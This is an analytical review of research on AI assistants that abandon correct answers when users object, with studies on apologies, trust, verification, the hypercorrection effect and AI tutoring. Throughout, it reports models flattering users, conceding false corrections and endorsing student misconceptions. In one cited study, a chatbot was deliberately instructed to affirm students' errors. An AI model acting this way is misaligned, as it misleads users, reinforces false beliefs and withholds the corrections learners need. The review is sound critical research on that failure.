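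An experiment could test the inference by recruiting people who hold some true and some false beliefs about science. The assistant would contradict every belief and invite the participant to reply with a reason. It would then concede or hold firm at random. A concession would be justified if the participant was right and false if not. Participants would rate the assistant's honesty and competence straight away, and again after learning the correct answers. If people can't tell the two kinds of concession apart, the first ratings should be about equal and only the second should differ. Another group, whose assistant agreed from the start, would show whether people rate an assistant more highly for conceding than for simply agreeing.

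### What a user can infer from an apology

Assistants often apologise without changing their answer. In the survey by Alnasser and colleagues, 32.7% of replies to a challenge contained an explicit apology, and most of the replies that apologised kept the original claim.

| Reply to the challenge | Kept the original claim | Softened, dropped or replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| With an apology | 58.7% | 41.3% |
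| Without an apology | 68.1% | 31.9% |

The odds that a model kept its claim were about 1.4 to 1 when it apologised and 2.1 to 1 when it didn't. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.66, where 1 would mean no link between apologising and changing a claim. Apologies were therefore only weakly linked to changes of claim.

An apology is weak evidence that a chatbot has changed its claim. The published percentages imply that models apologised in about 39% of the replies that changed the claim and 30% of those that kept it, so an apology is only about 1.3 times as likely when the claim has changed. By Bayes' rule, someone who knew only that a reply contained an apology should raise their estimate of the chance of a change from 35% to 41%.

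Chatbots apologised more often when the scripted user objected more forcefully. Apologies appeared in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges, 33.1% of replies to medium ones and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, without a matching rise in changed claims. When a user says "That's completely false" and gets an apology, the chatbot may mostly be responding to the user's tone. *Chatbot Apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) also discusses this readiness to apologise, and Ashktorab and colleagues cite it when describing chatbots as servile by default, whether or not the situation calls for it.

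How reliably an apology signals a changed claim also depends on the model. When Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 apologised, they kept their claim more than 85% of the time. When Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B apologised, they backed down more often than not. Few users could know which of these their own assistant tends to do.

An apology also doesn't show that the first answer was wrong. About 96% of first answers to the factual questions were correct. If models apologised as often on these questions as they did overall, at least 88% of their apologies would have followed a correct answer, even if they had apologised for every wrong one. The share is probably lower in ordinary use, because the scripted user disputed every answer and real users are presumably more selective.

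The exact wording of an apology might be more informative. Reviews such as *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) separate the apologetic phrase from other parts of an apology, such as an explanation or an acceptance of responsibility. One model in the survey wrote "I apologize if there was a misunderstanding", which admits no error, and repeated that oxygen has atomic number 8. A model can also accept responsibility without changing its answer. Another model, challenged on the year the Berlin Wall fell, told the user they were right, repeated its original answer of 1989 and apologised "for the error".

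An apology followed by the same answer could mislead users in two ways. Alnasser and colleagues worry that users will take the apology for a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered. Users with a misconception might instead take the apology as agreement. Suppose a user believes that Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons, and the assistant writes "You're right, I apologise" before repeating that Earth's tilt causes them. If the user reads only the opening, they could leave surer of their belief. The survey had no real users, so it can't show how often either misreading happens.

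## Do people learn to discount an assistant that is often wrong?

A single apology is weak evidence of whether the assistant's first answer was right, but most people use the same assistant many times. After enough bad answers, they might learn to take its agreement less seriously. Jones and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using four experiments with preregistered hypotheses. People learned to discount a bad adviser when the researchers showed them the right answers, but there was little sign that they did so without that feedback.

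### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They also rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were tricky enough that people did about as well as they would have by guessing. Each person then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

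The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and took the participant's side in two of the four. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often people then switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Participant's confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback on right answers | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
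|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 people) | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 people) | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (106 people) | 95%, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third (97 people) | 95%, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth (140 people) | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Each person gave only one of these final answers, so some of the percentages are based on few cases. In the third experiment, the gap between 38% and 48% amounts to about five people and could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an adviser more persuasive. The groups were also too small to rule out that people learned a little without feedback. In the second experiment, people were very unsure about the questions and nearly everyone switched, which left little room for a bad record to matter. The firmest result is that feedback greatly increased the effect of the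 adviser's record. Jones and colleagues found this by comparing the first two experiments and confirmed it in the third by assigning feedback at random.

People without feedback were somewhat able to tell good arguments from bad ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, an adviser who disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But people who had resisted several wrong answers were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

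People trusted the AI from the start. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, when people knew nothing about the AI's record, it persuaded 83% of those it disagreed with. A good record did little to raise that share, and a mixed record lowered it.

### What made the AI persuasive

The fourth experiment also used human advisers. Across 1,319 conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. The human advisers were ordinary participants, who had to argue against their own answer about half the time and wrote messages a quarter as long as the AI's. The result shows that people can follow an AI more often than an amateur, but it doesn't show how the AI would compare with a teacher or a doctor.

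The AI's arguments mattered more than the answer it gave. In the third experiment, 42% of people who had a conversation with the AI switched answers, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer.

The AI was only somewhat more persuasive when it was right. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record couldn't explain the result. It persuaded participants 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Using a statistical model, they estimated that this advantage grew from about 1 percentage point for someone 50% sure of their answer to 17 points for someone 90% sure. Most of this increase came from people who were right, who became harder to mislead as their confidence rose. People who were wrong stayed fairly easy to correct, and the model predicts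 that the AI would persuade 77% of them even at 90% confidence.

This figure is encouraging because it suggests the seasons user might have accepted the tilt explanation if the assistant had kept arguing for it. But the participants were not particularly attached to their views about billiard balls, and the AI had instructions to persuade them as effectively as possible.

When the AI flattered people in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high, after controlling for how they had opened the conversation. This is a correlation, and flattery can't be essential to persuasion, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves more expert in the subject were not.

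### When the adviser gave in

The AI conceded in 4% of its conversations despite instructions not to, nearly always when it was defending a wrong answer. It conceded in one of 1,467 conversations where it was arguing for a right answer.

These concessions give some idea of how people treat an argument the assistant has retracted. When the AI disagreed with people, 71% adopted its answer if it didn't concede, compared with 8% if it did. Some of that difference must come from the participants, since those with the best objections were probably the most likely to win a concession. Still, if people dismiss a retracted right answer as readily as these participants dismissed wrong ones, the seasons user will learn little from the tilt explanation.

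In the fifth conversation, the adviser disagreed with the participant, who had to decide which of them was right. An assistant that concedes removes that conflict, so the user has even less reason to look anything up. Users who don't check get none of the feedback that people used to learn to discount a bad adviser.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

People who never learn the right answers can treat an assistant's agreement as a clue to its accuracy, as they do with human advisers. For two-choice questions, Pescetelli and Yeung give the formula behind this. If one person is right with probability a, another is right with probability b, and they judge independently, they will agree with probability

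ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose a user is right 70% of the time and an assistant's first answers are right 90% of the time. They will both be right on 63% of questions and both be wrong on 3%, so they will agree on 66%. A less accurate assistant would agree with the user less often, so a user who is usually right can use agreement to rank assistants by accuracy.

The formula fails for an assistant that changes its answers to match the user's. Suppose this user asks 100 questions and objects to every answer they disagree with. They will make 34 objections, 27 mistaken and 7 right.

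| How the assistant treats objections | Final answers that match the user's | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects them all | 66 | 90 |
| Accepts only the 7 right ones | 73 | 97 |
| Accepts them all | 100 | 70 |

A user who judges by agreement will rate the last assistant as perfect, although its final answers are exactly as accurate as the user's own. The results are worst on the disputed questions, where only 7 of the 34 answers it changed (21%) are now right. Users could in principle spot the problem, but only if they know how often they are wrong themselves. If a user is right 70% of the time, an independent adviser can't agree with them on more than 70% of questions, even if the adviser is never wrong.

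Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, showed that people use a model's agreement with them as a clue to how good it is. They asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again, with advice from a computer model. The first 20 cases were ones that most people feel sure about. The model was right on 70% of these cases in every group, but it matched the usual answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group. The next ten cases were harder to call, and every group got identical advice on them. People whose model had agreed with them most were more likely to drop their own prediction for the model's than people whose model had agreed least, and they also thought it more accurate and more competent.

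In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before the harder cases began. Participants still didn't know which answers had been wrong, but their past agreement with the model no longer had a significant overall effect on how much they relied on it.

A third experiment found that people could come to rely less on a model when it disagreed with them on cases they felt sure about, at least when it otherwise shared their confident views. An assistant that concedes may avoid this loss of reliance, since it withdraws the answers that would have caused it.

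People also seem to trust AI advice more when the sources behind it agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that combined several sources of information. They followed it more when the sources agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time either way.

Lu and Yin's model never changed its answers, however, and correcting a system may itself lower people's opinion of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people reviewed images sorted by a computer model. Those who gave the model corrective feedback judged it less accurate than those who didn't, after accounting for its actual accuracy. So when an assistant yields to every correction, people could think better of it for agreeing in the end but worse of it for needing correction so often. Nobody seems to have measured which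 effect is larger.

### Whether people check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first of their three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot that randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting one. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

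The second figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and people whose chatbot was set to be wrong got 69% wrong, so most of those errors would probably have happened anyway. In many cases the chatbot must have endorsed a mistake the person was already inclined to make. That makes the experiment more relevant to false concessions, where the assistant also supports the user's own error.

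The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it reported 77% confidence in their answers overall, compared with 65% for those working alone. But they were right only about 51% of the time, compared with 46%, so less than half of the extra confidence was warranted. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were after every puzzle, and confidence was no lower on puzzles where the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer.

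That experiment also tested a remedy on 450 people. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for everyone else. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Shaw and Nave wanted people to solve the puzzles without other help, but Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made checking easy in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page and a web search button below it. The chatbot was wrong on half the questions. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened.

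Checking was mostly a personal habit: 82 people opened ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether people checked, so they weren't picking out the doubtful answers. People who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. This is a poor way to test an assistant that gives in under pressure, because it may just keep agreeing.

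Opening ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate either, though people who tended to consult other AI tools did better. Websites may not have helped because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A search would settle a question about the seasons much faster. People probably check less outside the study, since everyone in it had agreed to install the tracker and had a search button in front of them.

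Many participants wrote that they settled on an answer when their sources agreed. After a false concession, the seasons user has two sources that seem to agree, their own belief and the assistant's new answer, and may see no need for a third.

Half the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". Warmth didn't affect how much people checked, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues think warmth matters most when the chatbot is wrong, but their results don't clearly show that, because the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

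### Whether people notice

Users who could tell when an assistant was merely agreeing could protect themselves without looking anything up. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), however, 12 of the 24 people who worked on problems with both a sycophantic chatbot and an ordinary one said afterwards that they had noticed no difference. Participants rated both chatbots equally high on helpfulness and reliability. One explained that people absorbed in a task follow their own line of thought and don't notice.

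People may reveal more when asked directly. In their work on longer use, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how their assistant had behaved, and the answers helped confirm that the agreeable, neutral and challenging versions came across as intended. But people aren't asked such questions during an ordinary chat.

A false concession may be easier to notice than agreement from the start, because the assistant visibly contradicts itself. Half of the participants in *Invisible Saboteurs*, when asked about chatbots in everyday life, described ones that had given inconsistent answers in order to keep agreeing with them. They recognised this behaviour, which closely resembles a concession, at least in hindsight and with some prompting.

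*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who test for sycophancy. Some look for inconsistent answers or compare several assistants. Others give ChatGPT an argument they know is flawed and see whether it objects. Some eventually switched to a different assistant. These users were already suspicious, so their methods don't show how common such suspicion is.

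The flawed argument is a good test because it gives users feedback that they don't get in ordinary use. Suppose again that the seasons user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be discerning, yielding to 10% of wrong corrections, or a pushover, yielding to 80%. If it accepts one objection that the user knows is wrong, the user's estimate that it is a pushover should rise from 50% to 89%. If it later concedes about the seasons, the user should be about 32% sure of the distance theory, compared with 43% without the test.

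The test only works if the user is right about the test question. In experiments by Jones and colleagues that used deliberately tricky questions, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who was certain that Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons, and who used that question as the test, would see the assistant abandon the correct explanation, Earth's tilt, and conclude that it had passed.

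## What happens to learners when a tutor accepts their mistake?

Someone who is certain that distance from the Sun causes the seasons is unlikely to find the error alone. They need feedback, which in research on learning means information about whether an answer was right and what the right answer is. Psychologists were studying how feedback corrects errors long before chatbots existed, and their results suggest that a tutor who falsely concedes withholds a correction when it would have helped most.

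### Confident errors are the easiest to correct

Hearing only that an answer is wrong doesn't help learners much. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on learning through tests, reports that they also need the correct answer. In the seasons dispute, the assistant's first reply gives the correct answer.

In *The correction of errors committed with high confidence*, Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006) describe finding that strongly held errors were the easiest to correct, though they had expected them to be the hardest. In their original experiment, published in 2001, people answered general knowledge questions, rated their confidence, and saw the right answer whenever they were wrong. On a later retest, they wrote down three possible answers to each question and starred the one they believed.

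| Confidence in the first answer | First answers that were right | Errors corrected on the retest | Errors that still came to mind on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 61% | 51% |
| Medium | 39% | 81% | 86% |
| High | 89% | 87% | 77% |

The figures on errors come from only 23 people, so they are rough. But *Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019) lists studies that found the same pattern in children, young adults and, to a lesser extent, older adults. Psychologists call this pattern the hypercorrection effect.

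Surprise seems to be part of the reason. In Butterfield and Metcalfe's 2006 experiments, people had to detect a faint tone that often played while the right answer was on the screen. They missed the tone more often when they had just learned that a confident answer was wrong, which suggests that the correction absorbed their attention. They also did better on the final test on questions where they had missed the tone. Familiarity also plays a part. People tend to be confident about subjects they know something about, so the right answer is often one they have seen before.

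The original error stays in memory, as the last column of the table shows. But Butterfield and Metcalfe found that people who wrote down both the error and the right answer nearly always starred the right one, because they could tell from the feedback which was which. After a false concession, the seasons user may also remember both "tilt" and "distance", but the assistant has told them that the tilt was the mistake.

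Students can return to an error even after they have corrected it. Butler, Fazio and Marsh, in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, gave students a science test with questions such as what a camel stores in its hump. Students who took the test again six minutes later corrected 86% of their errors, according to Duke Today (2012). Those who retook it a week later were still more likely to correct errors they had been confident about than ones they had been unsure of, but some of the confident errors had come back. Learners may therefore need to hear the right answer more than once, and an assistant that retracts it after one objection gives it to them at most once.

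If people who argue with chatbots learned as these participants did, the most confident users would be hurt most by a concession, because they would have been the most likely to learn from a correction. But the participants had little reason to doubt the feedback, while a user who objects evidently doubts it. Metcalfe and Eich cite an experiment by Rich and colleagues in which people's belief in the feedback affected whether they corrected their errors. So probably far fewer than 87% of confident users would accept the tilt if the assistant held firm.

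A concession could also make a later correction more effective. If it leaves users surer of the distance theory, the truth will surprise them more when they hear it. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) found that delaying feedback did not weaken the effect. But users have to come across the right answer again, and a concession gives them less reason to look for it.

### Why a misconception needs refuting

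*Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) points out that researchers have mostly studied hypercorrection with trivia questions. Replacing one fact with another is fairly easy, but the distance theory is harder to replace because it explains something and fits the everyday experience of standing near a fire.

A learner who hears only the word "tilt" can fit it into the old theory by assuming that the tilt brings one hemisphere closer to the Sun. It does, but only by a few thousand kilometres out of about 150 million, too little to noticeably affect the weather.

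Explicit refutation deals with this problem. The teacher names the misconception, says it is wrong, gives a fact it can't explain, and offers an explanation that accounts for that fact. For a misconception about the seasons, the fact might be that Australia has summer in December. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, trace this approach to work by Posner and colleagues in 1982, which held that learners change their concepts by confronting inconsistencies in them. They also cite research on unrefuted misconceptions, which found that those about force and motion are stubborn and those about evolution and genetics can block later understanding.

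The assistant doesn't know what the user believes until the user objects, so its first answer may explain the tilt without mentioning distance. The objection reveals the misconception, which makes the second reply the assistant's first real chance to refute the distance theory. In a false concession, the assistant endorses the theory instead.

### What false feedback does

Most experiments on feedback use only true feedback, but Metcalfe and Eich ran five in which some of it was false. Students at Columbia University typed answers to general knowledge questions and rated their confidence. After each answer, they had to memorise a word that appeared in red for two seconds. In the third and fourth experiments, the red word was the right answer about half the time and a plausible wrong answer otherwise, and nobody told the students which. In the fifth, a message told them whether the word was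 right and gave the right answer if it wasn't.

After a test on the red words, the students answered the original questions again, this time giving the answers they believed were factually correct.

| First answer and feedback | Right at the end (third experiment, 24 students) | Right at the end (fourth experiment, 40 students) | Right at the end (fifth experiment, 24 students, truth of the feedback explained) |
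|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then true feedback | 56% | 42% | 63% |
| Wrong, then false feedback | 2% | 3% | 55% |
| Right, then true feedback | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Right, then false feedback | 69% | 87% | 99% |

In Metcalfe and Eich's experiments, students who started with a wrong answer reached the right one about half the time after true feedback and almost never after false feedback. Most of that gap probably comes from the missing correction, because a student who gets a question wrong and receives no feedback will rarely think of the right answer either. The experiments didn't include a group without feedback, so they can't show how much harm the false feedback did beyond withholding the correction.

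Students in the third and fourth experiments remembered false feedback on their errors about as well as true feedback. They remembered the false feedback better when they had been confident in their error, so surprise seems to help students remember false corrections, just as it does true ones.

Metcalfe and Eich suggest this is because people who make an error often lack the knowledge they need to spot false feedback about it. Their example is the question of which US state east of the Mississippi River is the largest. A student who correctly answers "Georgia" and then sees "Texas" can reject it, because Texas is west of the river. A student who answered "Minnesota" is evidently unsure where the river runs, and may accept Texas because it is very large. Similarly, the seasons user could reject the assistant's concession if they knew about summer in Australia, but then they probably wouldn't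 have objected.

Unlike this false feedback, a false concession endorses the learner's own error. In the fourth experiment, the false word matched the student's original error only about 3% of the time, so students almost always had to learn a new falsehood, whereas the seasons user only has to keep believing an old one.

The students in the fifth experiment at least saw both answers, as the seasons user does. Of those who started out wrong and received a false word to memorise, 55% finished with the right answer. But the messages correctly labelled which answer was true. Swapping those labels on some questions, so that students saw the right answer marked as a mistake and their own error as correct, would bring the experiment much closer to a false concession.

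The last row of the table is relevant to users who object without being sure, some of whom may have partly accepted the tilt and want to test it. In the third and fourth experiments, false feedback made some students give up correct answers, and a concession might lead these users to do the same.

### Learning with an agreeable chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs* tested real misconceptions in conversations with a chatbot. Jessica Bo and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two machine-learning programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. They had planted four faults in each. In the income program, for instance, the data contained ten times as many examples of one group as of the other.

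The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked on each program for 10 to 15 minutes with a different chatbot. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received another model's assessment of what the student seemed to have misunderstood. One had instructions to agree with the student's mistaken ideas, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected them.

| Outcome | More agreeable chatbot | Less agreeable chatbot |
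|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the program, as a share of what a full repair would achieve | 5% (could be chance) | 49% |
| Share of time students spent acting on advice that confirmed a mistake | 47% | 3% |
| Confidence in beliefs that were wrong at the start | No significant change | Fell |
| Confidence in beliefs that were right at the start | No significant change | No significant change |

Students asked the two chatbots the same number of questions based on misconceptions and relied on their advice about equally often, but the chatbots answered differently. One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a problem that didn't exist, received irrelevant code, and spent several rounds trying to make it run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

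Before and after the chat, students rated 12 statements about each program from −100 (sure it's false) to 100 (sure it's true). Their scores rose with confidence in true statements and fell with confidence in false ones. After adjusting for starting scores, students scored an estimated 22 points lower with the agreeable chatbot than with the other one. That estimate seems to apply to students who used chatbots less. For heavier users, the estimated difference was only about 4 points, but with so few students, the contrast between lighter and heavier users is very uncertain. The number of statements students got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the chatbots mainly affected how sure students were.

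In Bo and colleagues' study, students stayed about as sure of their false beliefs after using the agreeable chatbot, with no significant increase, while the less agreeable chatbot made them less sure. These results support a slightly weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions. As in Metcalfe and Eich's experiments, much of the harm was that students missed a correction they would otherwise have received.

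Correcting students didn't always work, either. One student thought a program couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere) because it used only six pieces of information about each person. The less agreeable chatbot explained directly that this was wrong. The student ignored the advice, still believed the theory at the end, and rated the chatbot unreliable for contradicting it. The seasons user could react to a firm assistant the same way.

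Most students didn't realise what had happened. Twelve noticed no difference between the chatbots, and another five noticed only differences in things like tone, formatting or depth of explanation. Some blamed themselves. One student thought they had done worse with the agreeable chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Learners who explain poor help this way will try to ask better questions next time, when they should instead doubt the answers.

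The study included only 24 students, all from one university, so the results need repeating. Each student used both chatbots, which makes a small sample more informative. A performance gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003), but individual results varied greatly, and some students made their program worse.

The design also made the contrast between the chatbots stronger than usual. In pilot tests, both gave similar answers to open-ended questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", so the researchers encouraged students to start with their own theories. The list of likely misconceptions made the less agreeable chatbot unusually good at correcting people. The lead researcher, who designed the experiment, was also one of the two people who judged when students had relied on bad advice.

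The study also did not directly test false concessions, because the agreeable chatbot endorsed mistakes when students first raised them and had no earlier correct answer to abandon. Students took the final quiz right after the chat and never had to repair a new program alone, so the study measured what they believed that day, not what they could do later.

### How AI models treat students' wrong answers

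Other researchers have used scripted students to test how often AI models fail to correct mistakes. The results show how often a learner might encounter this behaviour, but not how it would affect them.

In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Some questions came with no hint about what the student thought. In others, the student asked whether a particular answer was right or said they were unsure between two. The models had to reply with a single letter.

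The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, answered 68% of the questions correctly without a hint. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. A student with the right idea would therefore get the right answer about 83% of the time, and one with the wrong idea only about 53%. That gap is about 30 points, compared with about 8 for GPT-4o. Arvin worries that such tools could widen gaps between students, because they help those who already know the answer and mislead those who don't. At the time, people without a ChatGPT subscription sometimes got the smaller models, whose accuracy depended most on what the student mentioned.

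Those models are now old, and they had to answer with a single letter, without working through the problem. The student also named an answer in the opening question, before the model had given one. Arvin's test therefore measures initial agreement with the student, whereas Kasneci and Kasneci tested something closer to a false concession.

In the benchmark, a scripted student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student presses the point, and the tutor replies again. The benchmark covers maths, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. The student may use advanced terms that don't fit the lesson, such as relativity in a question about basic mechanics, claim that their notes or teacher support them, or plead with the tutor not to say they are wrong. The table shows how often the tutor's second reply endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction.

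| How the student pressed the point | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced terms that didn't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Notes, textbook or teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to be told they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Overall | 14.2% | 14.0% |

GPT-5.2 gave in to notes and pleas almost as often when the student sounded certain as when the student sounded tentative. If real students hypercorrect, meaning they are more likely to fix the mistakes they were confident in once corrected, the certain ones would benefit most from a tutor who holds firm.

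The reported overall rate is probably too low. Two models graded each reply, and the researchers settled the 530 cases where the models disagreed, judging that the tutor had given way in 520 of them. One of the graders, GPT-5.2, passed all 322 of its own tutoring replies that were finally counted as giving way. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both graders had passed and found that the tutor had given way in ten. If that share holds for all the replies that both graders passed, the overall rate would be about 23%.

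However, not all of these replies were false concessions. The graders scored only the tutor's second reply, so they treated a tutor that had never corrected the student the same as one that had corrected the student and then backed down. They could also fail a reply that was vague about the truth but did not abandon it. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that softening a correction can be good teaching, since harsh feedback can discourage some learners.

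### AI tutors can still teach well

Real students can learn a great deal from AI tutors that sometimes accept their mistakes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. When students got the first question on a topic wrong in their online maths exercises, they received a pre-written hint about their mistake, a chat with a qualified teacher, or a chat with LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching. A teacher checked every message from LearnLM.

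| Help after a wrong answer | Right on a second try at the same question | Right on at least one later question on the topic | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a teacher | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column best measures learning because students answered that question without help. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors could be due to chance, but its lead over the hints is almost certainly real.

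The conditions made a false concession unlikely. Before the chat began, the software gave LearnLM the misconception behind the student's answer, and LearnLM had instructions to help students find their own mistake. A teacher would also have had to approve any draft that accepted the mistake. Teachers approved about three quarters of the 3,617 drafts with almost no changes, and a later review found only five factual errors. Teachers mostly stepped in because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience.

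In the summer of 2026, a much larger trial tested unsupervised AI tutors. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people practice tests for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Between two 27-question tests, participants spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or roughly one and a half to two extra right answers. The average gains from AI and human tutors differed by 0.6 points, and the researchers counted them as equivalent.

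These are good results for AI tutors, though the final test came immediately, and no group practised alone for comparison. Doing well in a session doesn't guarantee lasting learning. Northcutt and colleagues cite a high-school maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students did better in practice with AI help that had no safeguards, but worse once it was removed. That experiment compared kinds of help and didn't isolate the effect of a tutor accepting a mistake.

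### What average gains leave out

In the GRE trial, students could press a button to disagree after an AI tutor marked a practice answer, then move on. They did this on 523 of 21,769 maths problems (2.4%) and 120 of 23,694 verbal ones (0.5%).

Nobody checked who was right in each case. Some disputes were probably justified, because on maths, the AI tutors whose examples experts rated as more accurate received far fewer disputes. With GPT-5.4 mini, students disputed about 11% of the maths problems they answered. Pressing the button also did not prompt the tutor to reconsider, so these records show how often students disagreed but not how often a tutor gave in.

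They do help to show why an average gain could conceal the harm from false concessions. There were 1,139 maths sessions with AI tutors, so students disputed an answer about 0.46 times per session. Suppose that half of those disputes were mistaken, that the tutor gave way to 14% of the mistaken ones, as in Kasneci and Kasneci's benchmark, and that each false concession cost the student one question on the final test. One question out of 27 is worth 3.7 percentage points, so the average loss would be

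0.46 × 0.5 × 0.14 × 3.7 ≈ 0.1 percentage points

The trial could not have detected a loss that small, because its estimate of the difference between AI and human tutors has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. But the student who received the false concession would lose 3.7 points, more than half of what the average student gained from an hour with an AI tutor.

The real number of disputes may be higher, because students could also argue in the chat without pressing the button. Outside a study, they may argue even more often, or about beliefs that matter more to them than a practice question.

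To isolate the effect on learning, researchers would have to decide at random whether the tutor gives way, then test the student later on a fresh problem. Comparing students who disputed answers with those who didn't would not isolate it, because students who dispute a right answer probably understand the subject less well to begin with and might score lower whatever the tutor said. Students who win a concession may also know more than those who don't. After the test, the researchers would have to correct the misled students, as Metcalfe and Eich did by showing everyone the right answers at the end.

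## Can an assistant reject a mistaken correction without losing the user?

When the user in the seasons example insists that summer comes because the Earth is nearer the Sun, the assistant can do more than give in or repeat itself. The table gives short versions of five possible replies.

| Reply | Short version |
|---|---|
| Yield | "You're right, I apologise. Summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun." |
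| Hold firm bluntly | "No, that's wrong. The tilt causes the seasons." |
| Hold firm with a reason and a way to check | "The distance does vary, but if it caused the seasons, Australia would have summer in July. Compare Sydney's temperatures in January and July." |
| Ask for the user's evidence | "What makes you think distance is the cause?" |
| Admit real uncertainty | "The tilt causes the seasons. The distance varies by about 3%, and I'm less sure how much that changes temperatures." |

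Nobody appears to have compared all five replies on people who were wrong about a fact. Yielding spares the user an argument but withholds the correction. The blunt reply keeps the right answer but gives the user no new reason to accept it. That probably matters, because in the experiments by Jones and colleagues the AI persuaded people mostly through its arguments.

### When contradiction works

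Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, tested something close to an assistant keeping its answer and explaining why. They recruited 375 adults who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Each person rated 16 myths from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and explained why they believed the one they rated highest.

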